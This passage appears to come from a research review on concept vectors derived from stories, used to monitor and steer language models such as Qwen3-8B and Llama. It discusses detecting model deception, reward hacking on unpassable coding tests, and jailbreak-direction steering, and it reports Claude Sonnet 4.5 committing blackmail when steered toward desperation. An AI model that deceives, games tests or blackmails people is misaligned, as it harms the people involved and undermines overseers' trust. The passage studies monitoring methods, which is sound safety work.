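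Vectors made with one genre left out separated that genre's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.999. Vectors made from one writer model's stories and tested on the other's had a median of at least 0.993. This is good evidence that the vectors don't depend on a particular genre or writer. However, all the stories about a concept were based on the same one-sentence description, and they were meant to make the contrast clear.

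Scherbakov and colleagues also presented the same stories to Qwen3-8B in five formats, including plain text, a user's message and an assistant's reply. The vectors had average cosines of about 0.92 to 0.97 across formats, and they conclude that the direction does not depend on the prompt format. But they changed only the text around the stories and averaged activations over the stories. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had the model write new text in each format and got cosines below 0.5. The story vectors are therefore stable when the surrounding text changes, but they may not be stable when the model expresses the trait in another way.

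To test on ordinary text, the researchers ranked 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 web passages by their scores on each concept. An LLM judge checked the 128 highest-scoring texts for each side. Every concept had at least one confirmed example in each of three model families. Between 1,025 and 1,030 of the 1,036 concepts had at least 16 confirmed examples, and 920 to 953 had at least 64.

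These results show that the vectors can find real examples, but not how many they miss. A concept could also reach 16 examples even if most of its highest-scoring texts were false positives. A developer needs to know both error rates, and measuring them would require labels for a random sample of texts as well as for the highest-scoring ones.

Steering worked for most concepts. The best average scores were 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2, on a measure that combined the answer's relevance and fluency with how strongly it expressed the concept. The most convincing test compared steering away from directions linked to jailbreaks with steering that used random directions of the same strength. In Qwen, the jailbreak directions lowered a harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079, while the random ones lowered it only to 0.377. In Llama, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201 with the jailbreak directions and to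 0.332 with the random ones.

### A concept in the text and a trait in the model

Finding deception in a web page is different from detecting that the model is deceiving someone. A vector made from stories about liars may respond whenever deception is the subject, including when the model is honestly summarizing a fraud trial. Four kinds of answer would separate the two possibilities:

| | Deception is the subject | Deception is not mentioned |
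|---|---|---|
| The model is honest | An accurate summary of a fraud trial | A correct sales figure |
| The model deceives | A summary that deliberately hides the verdict | A deliberately false sales figure |

The answers in the left column will score higher if the vector detects the subject, and those in the bottom row will score higher if it detects what the model is doing. The tests on web text and chat logs cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the judge checked only whether a passage expressed the concept, not whether the model was acting on it.

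Scherbakov and colleagues came closer to monitoring behavior when they gave models coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In Qwen3-8B, the scores for sycophancy and confirmation bias rose on turns when the model ran the tests and fell when it wrote to a file. A simpler explanation than the model becoming more sycophantic each time it runs a test, which is still possible, is that test commands and blocks of code are different kinds of text. With 1,036 vectors to choose from, some would also match this pattern by chance. The researchers warn that a high score may come from "a nearby or correlated direction". A more direct test would compare the reward-hacking score between episodes in which the model cheated and episodes in which it did not.

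Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors also came from stories, and steering toward "desperate" made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much more likely to commit blackmail. That result alone doesn't show whether the "desperate" score normally rises and falls with the emotional tone of Claude's text. If it always did, a developer could get the same information by reading the text. If the score sometimes rose while the text stayed calm, and blackmail was more common in those cases, the score could provide a warning that the text did not. To check, researchers could group unsteered transcripts by how desperate they sound to human readers and test whether the score still predicts blackmail within each group.
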